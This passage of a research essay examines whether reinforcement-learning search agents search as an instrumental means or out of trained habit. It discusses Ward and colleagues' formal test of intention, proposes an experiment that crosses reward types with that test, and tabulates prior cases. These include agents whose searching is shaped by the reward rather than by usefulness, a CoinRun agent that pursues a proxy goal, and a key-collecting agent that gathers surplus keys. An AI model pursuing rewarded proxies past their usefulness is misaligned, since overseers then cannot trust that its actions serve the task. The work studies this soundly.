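### A formal test for instrumental goals

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that makes the test with supplied evidence more exact. An agent intends to bring about an outcome if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed under it. In their example, Alice waters her plants but would no longer want to if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them to make them grow. The definition covers means as well as final goals.

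In simplified form, let π be what the agent does, π′ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y the outcome in question. The agent intends Y if

E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π),

and if no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. The second condition excludes side effects.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to an agent, and the agent would be right 40% of the time from memory and 80% of the time after reading a certain passage. If searching for the passage subtracts 0.05, searching is worth 0.75 and answering at once is worth 0.40. If the agent were sure to have the passage anyway, answering at once would be worth 0.80, so it would not search. The agent therefore searches to get the passage. Now suppose it also values the act of searching at 0.10. Searching is then worth 0.85, so the agent would search even if it were sure to have the passage.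 It therefore searches partly for the sake of searching.

We cannot observe these utilities directly in a language model, so Ward and colleagues add a version that depends only on behaviour. The experimenter fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. They apply this to an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the right, so it did not intend to get the coin, or at least getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running to the right. Similarly, an agent that sends its usual queries when it already has the evidence in front of it was not searching simply to obtain that evidence.

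Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Search agents don't meet that standard. The behavioural version can also mislead when fixing the outcome changes something else. In one of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user about explosives. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

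An agent could also pass this test out of habit, if it has learned to search whenever its text contains no search results and to answer whenever it contains some. Supplying the passage in the format of a search result would stop such an agent from searching but would not show why it had been searching. The experimenter should therefore supply the evidence in forms that never appeared in training, such as the user's own words.

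### Crossing the two rewards with the tests

No experiment yet combines a controlled training history with these tests. One could train 20 copies of a single base model, far fewer than the roughly 100 training runs in Zhao and colleagues' study. Half the copies would receive an outcome-only reward, and the other half would receive that reward plus StepSearch's reward for each search that finds new evidence. In each group, five copies would train only on questions that require searching, and five on an even mix of those and questions the model can answer from memory. Repeated runs are essential because agents with the same reward can differ greatly in how much they search.

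The experimenters would then freeze the agents and put each one through all the tests, along with a copy of the base model that had no search training. Schulz and Scheuber recommend this kind of baseline. Researchers can still test an earlier version of a model, which they can't do with a person. The comparison should also use agents that search equally often on ordinary questions. Otherwise an agent that searches more on the tests might simply search more everywhere.

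Suppose, again with invented figures, that the untrained copy sends a query on 25% of questions when the evidence is already in the prompt. If agents with the outcome-only reward do so on 30% and agents with the step-level reward on 70%, then the direct reward created most of the needless searching. Unrewarded searching would look like a means that agents use flexibly, which fits instrumental convergence but is only a weak habit. If both groups search on 70%, an outcome-only reward can produce as strong a habit as a direct reward. That would be the best evidence of an instrumental habit that such an experiment could provide. If both stay near 25%, training added little to the model's existing tendency to search.

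The two sets of questions test the argument that right answers reinforce searching just as well. When every question requires a search, the two rewards should favour mostly the same attempts, so the agents should behave similarly. With the mixed set, the agents should differ, because only the step-level reward rewards finding evidence the model already knew.

It would be useful to add a third reward, a pure potential difference as in TIPS. If incentives explain the needless searching, agents trained with this reward should behave like those trained with the outcome-only reward. If they instead search needlessly as often as agents trained with StepSearch's reward, the cause would have to be the reinforcement of individual queries, which the theorem about the best policy doesn't cover.

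### The cases compared

The table lists the main cases. The fourth column refers to tests of a finished agent in which the experimenter made searching useless or redundant, gave it a downside, or changed the task in a comparable way.

| Case | What the reward paid for | Did searching track usefulness? | Was a frozen agent tested? | What the case supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues' agent with random passages | Very probably right answers alone | Yes, it stopped during training | Only with working engines | Usefulness sustained the searching |
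| Rousseau and colleagues' Search-R1 agent | Right answers and format | Unclear, costs rose with bad documents | Yes | Persistence, or failure to notice |
| Tang and colleagues' GRPO agents | F1 score of the answer | No, they searched whenever memory would have done | Yes | Habit or caution |
| DeepResearcher and ASearcher checking found answers | Good answers and format | Unknown | No | Too little to separate habit from usefulness |
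| R1-Searcher | Searching first, answers later | Partly, harder questions led to more searches | Only for over-searching | A direct reward started the searching |
| StepSearch | Answers, query wording and new evidence | Partly, the larger agent found more with fewer searches | No | Effective searching that the reward explains |
| IGPO in Zhao and colleagues' study | Right answers and gains in their probability | No, three searches at every turn limit | Yes, with new turn limits | A fixed routine |
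| TIPS | Right answers and a potential difference | Not reported | No | Incentives like those of an outcome-only reward |
| Key-collecting agent in Ngo and colleagues | Opening boxes | No, it collected surplus keys | Yes | An unrewarded means can outlast its use |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Success in the games | Apparently, judging mainly by total reward | No | Exploration can arise without a bonus |

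The agent given random passages is the best evidence that an outcome-only reward favors searching because it is useful, but it is a poor example of a habit because it stopped searching during training.

Tang and colleagues' agents come closest to showing a search habit that formed without a direct reward for searching, but they may have searched out of caution. If they still searched when the evidence was already in the prompt, caution would be a much weaker explanation.

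The key-collecting agent remains the clearest case of a system that keeps pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful, but it is much simpler than a language model. Nobody has reported an equally clear result for a search agent trained with either outcome-only or step-level rewards.
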